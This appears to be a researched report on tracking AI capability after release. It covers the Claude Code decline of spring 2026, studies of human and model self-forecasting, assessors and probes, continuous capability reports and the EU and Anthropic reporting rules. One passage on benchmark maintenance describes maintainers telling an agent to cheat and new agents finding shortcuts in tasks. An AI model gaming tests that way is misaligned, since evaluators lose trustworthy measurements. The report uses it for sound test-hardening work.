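Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the session record so that the model can see why it made each edit. To make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour, Anthropic planned to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again on every later turn and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current step disappeared. Users saw the agent forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also prevented the system from reusing stored computation, which Anthropic thinks is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

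The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which most tests never create. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's staff. One ran only inside the company, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

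Long-idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, are normal for some people. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 open when he wrote about the report, and he estimates that he spends more time in such sessions than in new ones (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, 2026).

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so Anthropic added an instruction to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions one at a time to measure each line's effect. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic removed the length limits.

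If an evaluator runs enough tests, one of them will probably show a drop by chance. This drop is more convincing because it appeared in both models. A small public tracker had almost no chance of detecting it. The instruction was live for four days, in which MarginLab would have done about 200 runs at its usual rate, and the margin of error on 200 runs is nearly 7 points even if the baseline is known exactly.

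MarginLab's tracker doesn't seem to have raised an alarm over the earlier changes either. On 6 April, when the lower effort setting and the reasoning bug were both active, a Hacker News commenter noted that its status was "Nominal" (the comment is copied on frontpage). The tracker's benchmark runs presumably don't sit idle for an hour, so they wouldn't have triggered the bug. The lower effort setting may have had too small an effect for the tracker to detect.

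### What users contributed

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March, but at first couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in user feedback. The three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like a general decline. The company's own evaluations and daily use didn't reproduce the problems. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the faults because people sent reports through the product's feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce.

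Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, published a much larger analysis. It covered 6,852 Claude Code sessions and 234,760 tool calls from January to March 2026, according to Reliable Data Engineering. BlockPort describes what is apparently the same analysis, in which the measured depth of the model's reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February and the number of files the agent read per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0.

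These numbers describe how the agent worked and don't measure how often it succeeded, although an agent that reads less code before changing it will probably make more mistakes. The dates also don't fit Anthropic's explanation well, because reasoning declined before the first of the three changes. Something else may have altered the agent's behaviour in February, or the measure may reflect a change in how much reasoning Claude Code recorded.

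### Repairs and criticism

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changed Claude Code's standing instructions, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. It said it would test changes that might reduce intelligence for longer and release them gradually. It also gave its code-review tool access to more of the surrounding code, after Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug with that extra context and Opus 4.6 did not. It opened an account on X to explain product decisions and reset all subscribers' usage limits.

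*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many customers were still angry because Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some cancelled their subscriptions, and several said they felt "gaslit". Dave Kennedy, chief executive of the security company TrustedSec, welcomed the repairs but said "a month to get this out is crummy". Anthropic denied that it had been opaque and pointed to its detailed account of the causes.

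Some customers suspected that Anthropic had reduced quality to save scarce computing power. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models, but acknowledges that demand has stretched its infrastructure. Both the suspicion and the denial are compatible with what happened, since lower effort saves computation without altering the model. Anthropic says it lowered effort mainly to shorten waits, and that the change also made users' limits last longer.

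The size of the decline is still unclear. Anthropic gives a figure, 3%, only for the length instruction. Kennedy's team measured a 47% drop in code quality, but this combines defects, security problems and task completion, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's figure. Nolan also cites a test by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. The test compares different models, so it doesn't measure how the same product differed before and after a change.

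Faults outside the model also caused similar complaints about Claude in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* argues that apparent declines in models often come from the software or infrastructure around them. A tracker therefore has to test the product as people use it, including in sessions they leave and resume. To find the cause of a decline, an evaluator can run the old and new versions side by side on the same tasks, which removes much of the noise from comparing different days. Customers can do this only if the provider keeps the old version available.

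## Can users know whether a request is within the system's ability?

A published score is an average, so users can't tell from it whether a particular request will succeed. They might guess from experience, ask the system, or use separate software trained on the system's past successes and failures.

### Guessing from a few answers

People judge an AI system roughly as they would a new colleague, by watching it do a few things and guessing at the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied these guesses with an online survey. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The survey, which didn't name any models, collected 18,972 before-and-after estimates on questions from 79 benchmark tasks.

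For most random pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's estimates of whether it would answer the other correctly. When people did revise their estimates, they reasoned much as they would about a person, and this sometimes misled them. For example, Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about three footballers swapping positions, then failed a problem with almost the same wording. Respondents who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would get the second problem right.

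Users' misplaced confidence can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets no wrong answers. The same user might conclude that the second model can do all mathematics. If the user then asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

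Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models, all now old. They used a program trained on the survey to predict what people would believe, then scored how well the predicted beliefs matched each model's results. For a user who relies on a model when its chance of success seems above 50%, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For a user who requires 99%, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. That gap is only 0.013, and each score comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order could be due to chance.

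The similarity of the scores is more informative. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score mostly measures how much people doubt the model on questions it gets wrong. All eight scores were close to 0.38 or 0.39. People would therefore have given every model, strong or weak, roughly a 60% chance of answering correctly on the questions it got wrong.

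### Judging the answer itself

A user who can't predict success might still be able to recognise a bad answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people and three older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o). In the first experiment, 122 participants read a model's answer with its usual explanation and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

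The researchers used the AUC to measure how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones. Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. People's estimates scored 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

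On multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were right much more often than they were. The choice of questions may explain part of this overestimate. The researchers selected questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of its set correctly, so someone used to a higher success rate would expect too much.

In the second experiment, the other 179 participants saw explanations that varied in length and in the confidence they expressed. "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence and "I am sure" raised it. Longer explanations also raised confidence, but they didn't help people spot mistakes. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a statement of confidence.

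Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability. There, people's confidence was closer to the truth and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, presumably because few of them knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Outside an experiment, a warning could at least prompt people to look up the answer.

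### Ten predictions

A system's own forecasts are *calibrated* if they come true as often as stated, so that tasks given a 70% chance succeed 70% of the time. Suppose an agent makes ten predictions before starting work:

| Stated chance | Tasks | Successes | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 60% | 5 | 1 | 20% |

The average forecast is 75% and the success rate is 40%, so the agent is overconfident by 35 percentage points. The *expected calibration error* is the average absolute gap between forecast and success rate across groups of forecasts, weighted by the number of tasks in each group. Here it is also 35 points, or 0.35, because the forecasts are too high in both groups.

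The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0:

Brier = [3(0.9 − 1)² + 2(0.9 − 0)² + 1(0.6 − 1)² + 4(0.6 − 0)²] / 10 = 0.325

A lower Brier score is better, and the agent's is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. Its forecasts are still informative, because the tasks it rated higher succeeded more often, giving an AUC of 0.71. If the agent had stated 60% and 20% instead, its calibration would be perfect and its Brier score would fall to 0.20, but its AUC would stay at 0.71 because the ranking would not change. A good ranking is mainly what a user needs when choosing which of ten tasks to delegate first, but deciding whether to delegate a task at all requires good calibration.

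### What models predict before they start

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chances of solving 1,140 short programming tasks before trying them. All were overconfident. Most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them, but newer and larger models were generally no better at this than older and smaller ones. The Claude models did improve as their general ability increased, although most of them still ranked tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models. Barkan and colleagues switched off reasoning for this test because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its estimate.

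Three studies cover newer models and harder work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro and collected forecasts before, during and after the work. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, with two small models on command-line tasks. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and then to attempt them.

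| Study | Model | When it made the forecast | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | After the work | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | After the work | 77% | 22% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | After the work | 61% | 27% |
| Suvarna and colleagues | GLM-5.2 | Before | about 86% | 73% |
| Suvarna and colleagues | Tmax-9B | Before | about 77% | 55% |
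| Suvarna and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Before | about 80% | 42% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Before | 62% | 10% |

GLM-5.2 looks much better calibrated than the small models, but mainly because it succeeds more often. The three models' average forecasts are within about 9 percentage points of each other, while their success rates differ by as much as 31 points. On one task from a harder benchmark, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 then solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

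The newest model looks worst in the conjectures study, but that test was unusually severe. Nobody had solved these problems, and selecting those with the highest forecasts also tends to select the most inflated forecasts. After removing conjectures that were already solved or badly stated, Khaitan and colleagues found that the model had solved 9 of the remaining 87 problems, compared with the roughly 54 implied by its forecasts.

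The ranking was more useful, with an AUC of 0.714, almost the same as in the ten-prediction example. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it had assigned at least a 75% chance of success, about twice as many as expected from 17 problems chosen at random. This is encouraging, but there were only nine solutions in total, and five of them came from two arguments that each settled several related problems.

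Models may forecast poorly partly because they know how AI systems generally behave but little about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions with their behaviour in four tests, one of them about capability. Frontier models' descriptions of themselves were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models. When frontier models saw the test items first, their predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

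### Does the forecast improve during the work?

An agent may not get better at forecasting whether it will succeed as it works on a task, even though it learns more about the task. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models up to 70 tool calls on each of 499 programming tasks and asked for a new forecast after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

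In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the newer agents' forecasts of success fell instead. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters. But its forecast fell slightly more on tasks it went on to solve (46 points on average) than on tasks it failed (38 points), so a user who stopped the agent when its forecast dropped would have ended runs that were going to succeed as well as runs that were going to fail.

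Reviewing the finished work didn't help much. A fresh copy of the same model reviewed each proposed code change and estimated the probability that it was correct. For all three models, these estimates separated successes from failures slightly less well than forecasts made before any code was written, although with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. On one task, the forecast was 45% because the agent might not find the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer saw a plausible-looking change and estimated 82%, but the change was wrong.

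A second opinion from another company's model may be no safer. Before work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Agents can also learn from being told about their failures. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in sequence, each of which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models could solve half the tasks, so a model that accepted everything would break even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon declined about half the contracts and began to make a profit. GPT-4.1 also saw its failures, but hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing. The models' choices were roughly rational given their forecasts of success, so the poor decisions came from inaccurate forecasts.

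Some requests are impossible because the agent lacks a tool or permission. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents often continue anyway, and that the model best at completing tasks was not the best at recognising impossible ones. An agent that recognises an obstacle may still not respond to it properly. In a test described in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), an agent identified 54 of 64 obstacles but met a strict standard for responding to them in only 26 cases.

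### Getting better forecasts from the same model

How well a model predicts its own success depends partly on how the question is worded. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), asking a model how much effort a task will take predicts success with less calibration error than asking how confident it is. When Kaddour and colleagues told reviewing models to look for bugs before giving an estimate, GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but its forecasts dropped by about the same amount for good and bad work. A simple statistical correction fitted to past results reduced the error to 0.01.

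That correction would make the forecasts more accurate on average but not much more useful. GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews had an AUC of only 0.58, so the corrected forecasts would mostly be close to its 35% success rate. The user would learn how often the agent succeeds overall but very little about whether it will succeed at the task at hand.

Training can improve how well an agent ranks tasks by its chance of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent on the outcomes of its own tasks, and the AUC of its forecasts at the first step rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Before training, in one check without random sampling, the agent forecast exactly a 50% chance of success on all 64 tasks. After training, it had some idea of which tasks it would solve, but it still couldn't tell a good first action from a bad one.

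### A separate predictor

A provider or operator can train another program to predict whether the model will succeed, instead of asking the model itself. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) calls this program an *assessor*. Training it requires past requests, a label for each showing whether the model succeeded, and features of the request that are available in advance. Success varies between models, so each model normally needs its own labelled results. An operator with good logs already has the requests, but labelling them involves all the difficulties of judging success from records of use.

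An assessor can reject a request before the model starts on it. PredictaBoard measures the share of requests that a user can accept while keeping the error rate below a chosen limit. Suppose a model would answer 80 of 100 requests correctly. If the assessor accepts 50 of the 100, and the model answers 48 of those correctly, the error rate falls from 20% to 4%, so half the requests are usable under a 5% limit. A weaker model whose failures are easier to predict might be usable on more of them.

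Unfamiliar requests are harder to assess because an assessor may have learned quirks of its training questions. PredictaBoard therefore trains assessors on one benchmark and also tests them on another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) addresses the problem by using the ratings of task demands described earlier instead of the exact wording. On unfamiliar tasks, its predictor had an AUC of 0.81 and a calibration error of 0.02. Rival predictors had AUCs of 0.79 and 0.74, so its advantage in ranking over the better rival was small. All of these tasks were text questions from existing benchmarks, which are very different from an agent's day of work on a company's files.

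A provider can also use a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading a request) to predict whether it will answer correctly. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained simple predictors, called *probes*, on activations recorded before the model wrote anything. To label the training questions, they ran each one 5 or 50 times, depending on the model. On mathematics, the simple probe's AUC for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort, even though the model answered more questions correctly at high effort. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at high effort but did slightly worse than the simple one at medium effort. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that more complex probes do not reliably help with unfamiliar data either.

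The same experiments suggest why human intuition is a poor guide. The more GPT-OSS-20B reasoned, the less its predicted failures matched the questions that students find hard. A user who judges requests by how hard they would be for a person may therefore be wrong more often when the system is set to think longer.

### What a product shows its users

Users can't read a commercial model's activations, and most have no labelled record of its failures, so they depend on what the product displays. A model name and an effort setting identify part of the configuration, which helps users look up the relevant test scores, but they don't show how likely a particular request is to succeed. Users may also leave a visible setting unchanged, as most people did with Claude Code's lower default effort.

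Even the model name is a weak guide to what the system can do if the service can switch models. A *router* is software that decides which model should handle each request. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to build one that sends easier questions to cheaper models. On one set of mathematics problems, it matched the best single model at 70% lower cost. Such a router already estimates each request's chance of success, so a product could show users that estimate at little extra cost.

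Switching models also makes a user's experience less useful, because someone who has learned how one model behaves may unknowingly be judging another model's answers. A provider may switch models for reasons other than difficulty, such as cost, heavy demand, or the withdrawal of the old model. Users need to know which model handled a request, and at what settings, to interpret any test result or past experience.

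Operators can learn about faults from status pages, often in very general terms. OpenAI posted a notice titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) at 11:02 on 27 October. Eight minutes later, it listed three affected services: Chat Completions and Responses, through which software sends requests to a model, and Batch, which processes many requests together. OpenAI wrote that it was investigating "a potential issue" and checking its effect on users.

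An operator could learn from this posting that GPT-6.1 Sol might have a problem and which services to watch. At that stage, OpenAI had not said what caused the problem, how large it was or which tasks it affected. "Degraded performance" could mean slow responses, failed requests or worse answers, and each calls for a different reaction. An operator can retry a failed request automatically, but a worse answer may reach a customer without anyone noticing. The problem may also have begun before the posting, so earlier answers may need checking too.

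The operator could run its own tests straight away. These would quickly reveal delays and failed requests, but a small test would probably miss a modest loss of quality. Until OpenAI gives more detail, a cautious operator might send important work to another model it has already tested, and keep a record of the requests GPT-6.1 Sol handled so it can check them later.

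## How could capability be reported continuously?

A continuing capability report would give operators measurements they could compare from month to month, whereas a status notice only warns that something may be wrong. The report's publisher would test the same service repeatedly and describe each test in enough detail for readers to tell a change in the service from a change in the test.

### A number with its conditions

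Verma (2026) argues in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that a test result is best read as a sentence that identifies the exact model, how the tester ran it and scored the answers, and what the tasks were, rather than as a bare number.

In one experiment, Verma gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, 1,319 school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K and changed only the limit on the length of its answers:

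| Limit (new tokens) | Correct | Answers cut off by the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The last column shows whether a low score is due to the model or the limit. Verma therefore wants every score reported with the limit, the range of answer lengths, the share of answers that reached the limit, and the stopping rules.

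A model's score also depends on the software used to run and score it. Verma took one fixed set of the model's answers and used three different programs to extract the final number from the text. The scores ranged from 54.59% to 90.37%. Verma also cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one reasoning model's score on the same benchmark varied by 16.6 percentage points across five *inference engines*, the programs that run a model.

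Current commercial services may vary much less than small open models do on school mathematics. But Verma could record every setting because the model ran on hardware the tester controlled. Someone testing a hosted service can't see the engine or the numerical precision, so only the provider can record them.

Verma recommends writing the record before the test starts, because one reconstructed afterwards may omit a setting that affected the score. Testers should also keep the raw answers. If they later find a fault in the scoring, they can rescore them without running the test again.

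### A specimen report

The report below is invented, including the bookkeeping service InvoiceDesk and all the numbers.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | InvoiceDesk 4.2, with a dated model version, medium reasoning effort, standing instructions (revision 31), a document reader, ledger search and an empty memory |
| Dates | 5–7 October 2026; previous test 6–8 July |
| Tasks | 400 requests drawn at random from customers' requests in June, with permission; one attempt each; marked by an accountant |
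| Success at three token limits | 50,000: 52% (±5 points); 200,000, the default: 68% (±5); 1 million: 74% (±4) |
| Attempts cut off | 31%, 9% and 1% |
| Computing cost per success | $0.19, $0.35 and $0.68 |
| Change since July, same tasks, default limit | −2 points (±3.5); 30 tasks went from success to failure and 22 from failure to success |
| Largest change by type of task | 60 tasks with scanned invoices: −25 points (±14); 18 went from success to failure and 3 from failure to success |
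| Changes to the service | New standing instructions on 2 September; new document reader on 21 September |
| Not tested | Sessions resumed after a long break; documents in languages other than English; accounts with months of saved memory; tools that customers add themselves |

The overall fall of 2 points could easily be due to chance, but the fall on scanned invoices probably isn't. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split as uneven as 18 to 3 would occur only about once in 700 tests, and having checked a handful of task types doesn't weaken this evidence much. The other 340 tasks went slightly better than in July, so the average barely moved. For this reason, Verma recommends reporting changes in both directions.

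The new document reader seems the likely cause, but InvoiceDesk also changed its instructions that month. It would have to test the two changes separately to be sure.

Measuring success at three token limits gives a rough curve, which helps operators whose limit differs from the default. Without the last row, customers may assume that the 68% figure applies to everything they do with the product.

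### When to measure again

A publisher could repeat the measurement on a fixed schedule, after a change to the service, when outsiders find a new technique, or after an incident, but none of these triggers covers every case.

| Trigger | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | Slow drift and unannounced changes | Anything that begins and ends between two dates |
| Change to the service | Damage from an update, possibly before customers receive it | Changes that the provider doesn't notice or doesn't announce |
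| New outside technique | Gains that people get from an unchanged model | Techniques that their inventors keep private |
| Incident | Failures that no test designer expected | Failures that nobody reports |

Anthropic blamed three changes for the decline of Claude Code in the spring of 2026. All three began and ended between 4 March and 20 April, so tests on 1 January and 1 July would have missed them. A rule to test after every change would have applied to all three. But Anthropic's tests before release missed two of the three faults, so the tests would also need to cover the kinds of use that a change affects.

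An outside technique can make a report out of date even if the provider changes nothing. For example, new memory settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score. A report based on the old settings would still have been accurate for those settings, but badly misleading about what customers could achieve.

Incidents reveal gaps in the tests, though only after something has failed. An operator can turn each incident into a new test, as IBM's GRAFITE system does with complaints.

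The triggers work best together, with the results of small tests determining when to run larger ones. The change-detection methods described earlier can supply the second trigger when a provider doesn't announce a change. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers sometimes start with part of a benchmark and run the rest only if the first results come close to an area of concern. They also run tests outside their planned schedule to check whether earlier findings hold.

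Full tests are too expensive to repeat often. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $359,000, so repeating them weekly would cost almost $19 million a year for one benchmark. One $18,800 run a month would cost about $226,000 a year, which a large provider could easily afford but most independent testers could not.

For ordinary office work, marking can cost more than computing. Computing for the InvoiceDesk test would cost about $340 across its three token limits. If the accountant spends five minutes on each of the 1,200 results and charges $60 an hour, marking would cost $6,000. An automatic marker would be much cheaper, but the publisher would have to check the marker.

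### Benchmarks that change

A long series of reports needs a stable set of tasks, but tasks contain mistakes and become too easy. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* proposes maintaining benchmarks like software, with frequent corrections and a version number for every task. A typical task in Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 20 files and about 4,000 lines of code, so its designers can't find all the mistakes by reading it.

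The size of a correction determines what happens to earlier results:

| Type of change | Example | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A correction that has no meaningful effect on scores | Reuse them |
| Minor | A new grading program that runs separately from the agent | Grade the saved work again |
| Major | A substantial change to the environment in which the agent works | Run the agents again |

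Suppose a leaderboard covers 20 systems, each of which attempts 100 tasks five times, for 10,000 attempts in total. If an update makes major changes to five tasks and minor changes to ten, the maintainers have to rerun 500 attempts and regrade 1,000. They can reuse the other 8,500.

Maintainers also test the tasks themselves. They check that a reference solution gets full marks and that an agent that does nothing gets none. They then tell another agent to cheat, and fix the task if it succeeds. Results from the public leaderboard reveal further faults, because new agents find shortcuts that older ones missed.

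Reusing results works well for a fixed model but less well for a deployed service. A result from March describes the service as it was in March, even if it appears on a leaderboard published in October. If the provider has withdrawn the old version of the service, nobody can run it on a task that has changed.

Replacing easy tasks can also make a system appear to decline. Suppose a system solves 60 of 100 tasks. If the maintainers replace 20 that it always solves with 20 that it never solves, its score falls to 40% even though the system hasn't changed. A continuing report should therefore give the change on tasks common to both versions of the test, as well as the new total.

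### An operator's checks before an update

An operator can't tell from a public benchmark whether an update will break its own product. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that operators test for this themselves. The operator first writes a *production contract*, a list of measurable rules that the model's output must satisfy. It then groups its tests by the kind of damage a failure would cause. A *compatibility gate* compares each group's results with the contract and sends the update for review if any group falls short.

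Their example is an assistant that writes software. Its database code must pass more than 95% of tests, all its structured data must follow the required format, and its code must have no security violations. Separate limits prevent an improvement in one area from hiding a failure in another.

Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Responses to requests for structured data varied most between models. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, which could break a program that expects a fixed format. Database and login functions varied less.

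One database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next. Chishti and colleagues think this suggests a silent change to the service, but the evidence is weak because they also found that the same prompt could pass in one run and fail in another. The trial was small and largely manual, and it compared models through Anthropic's public website, where the researchers couldn't keep the exact model version fixed. The trial shows that grouped tests can find problems, but not how often a gate would make the right decision.

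Strict gates will produce many false alarms. Suppose a model follows the required format 99.5% of the time, and the operator demands a perfect result on 100 tests:

Pr(passing the gate) = 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

The gate would stop about 39% of updates even if none of them changed anything. An operator can reduce this by running the old and new versions side by side and blocking the update only if the new one does clearly worse. For a rule that allows no failures, such as a ban on revealing passwords, checking every output in service is safer than relying on a sample.

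A gate also works only if the operator can refuse the update. When a provider changes the model behind an existing endpoint, customers may receive the new behaviour before anyone has tested it. The operator can then adjust its prompts or switch to another model, but it can't keep the old version. Dated model versions that stay available for a fixed period would help operators more than a longer announcement.

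### What providers have to report

The European Commission (2025) published a Code of Practice that providers can follow to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its transparency chapter commits providers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date and to give relevant information to companies that plan to build on their models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

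The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 providers. Providers that sign it prepare a Model Report for the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, by the time a model goes on the market. The report includes all the test results needed to understand the model's systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. It describes how the testers elicited the model's abilities and includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

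All four triggers appear in the Code. Providers update the Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models. They also update it whenever they have good reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The reasons listed include new tools or more inference compute, serious incidents, and advances in testing methods. If the provider itself makes the change, it has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Every update includes a dated list of changes, and the AI Office gets access within five business days of the provider's approval.

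A provider can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and other resources haven't changed. But it can't know that the capabilities are unchanged unless it keeps measuring them.

Reports of serious incidents have shorter deadlines. The first report is due within two days if the model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a major cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. These reports describe what happened. They don't have to include a new capability test, although the incident may require an update to the Model Report.

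The public may see only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Providers can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The reporting system is also designed around danger, so a fall in the quality of a coding assistant, like the one in the spring of 2026, would probably not require an update, because a loss of capability seldom undermines the case that a model is safe.

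Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, provides for *Risk Reports* and sets rules for their publication, redaction and outside review. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February and version 3.4 on 8 July. The blogger thezvi says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic will publish the reports online every three to six months. Anthropic says its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers since April.

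| Commitment | How often | Who receives it | Capability figures for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, transparency chapter | Kept up to date | Companies that plan to build on the model | None promised |
| EU Code, Model Reports | Before release, after important changes, and at least every six months for top models | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | High-level results on systemic risks, if a summary is published |
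| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Every three to six months | The public, with redactions; outside reviewers in some cases | Information about catastrophic risks, not success rates in everyday products |

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. thezvi is harsher, complaining that Anthropic promises to make a good argument but decides for itself what counts as one. Outside reviewers could partly address this complaint if they can choose their own tests, because a reviewer who only reads the company's results can find a bad argument but may never learn that an experiment is missing.

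The EU Code goes further and has providers give suitable independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to an approved one. Evaluators also get the models' written reasoning where available. If they follow the rules on responsible disclosure, the provider can't normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

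### What is ready and what is missing

Reporting duties don't create reliable methods. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, held three workshops with practitioners and reviewed the literature on monitoring AI after release. NIST's *New Report* summarises the results, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, and divides monitoring into six categories:

- *Functionality* covers whether the system still works as intended.
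- *Operations* covers whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service.
- *Human factors* covers the quality and transparency of its interactions with people.
- *Security* covers attacks and misuse.
- *Compliance* covers laws, standards and other rules.
- *Large-scale impacts* covers wider effects on people and society.

A capability report belongs mainly to the first category, but a reader may need the second to interpret it. If an overloaded server cuts an agent's work short, a tester may record lower capability when the real problem is operational.

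NIST lists detecting declining performance as a barrier to monitoring, along with logs scattered across different systems and keeping human checks in step with rapid releases. It leaves open how often to monitor and how to reduce the burden on customers. Its report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), quotes practitioners' repeated requests for guidance. The report catalogues problems, so an operator can use it to check for gaps in a monitoring plan but not to choose a test.

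In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) is more optimistic about the technology. Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use, based on the products of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. All four companies report the tokens used for each request and list reasoning tokens separately, so an operator could fill in the token and cost entries in the specimen report today.

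Ansari also rates the reporting of capability evaluations as ready, but in a limited sense. Amazon, Google and OpenAI have offered tools that let customers run tests and record the results, though OpenAI planned to close its tool on 30 November 2026. None of these tools cryptographically signs the results, so a reader has to trust whoever publishes the report to have run the test as described and to have included the bad results. Ansari thinks signed, independently verifiable results need more research.

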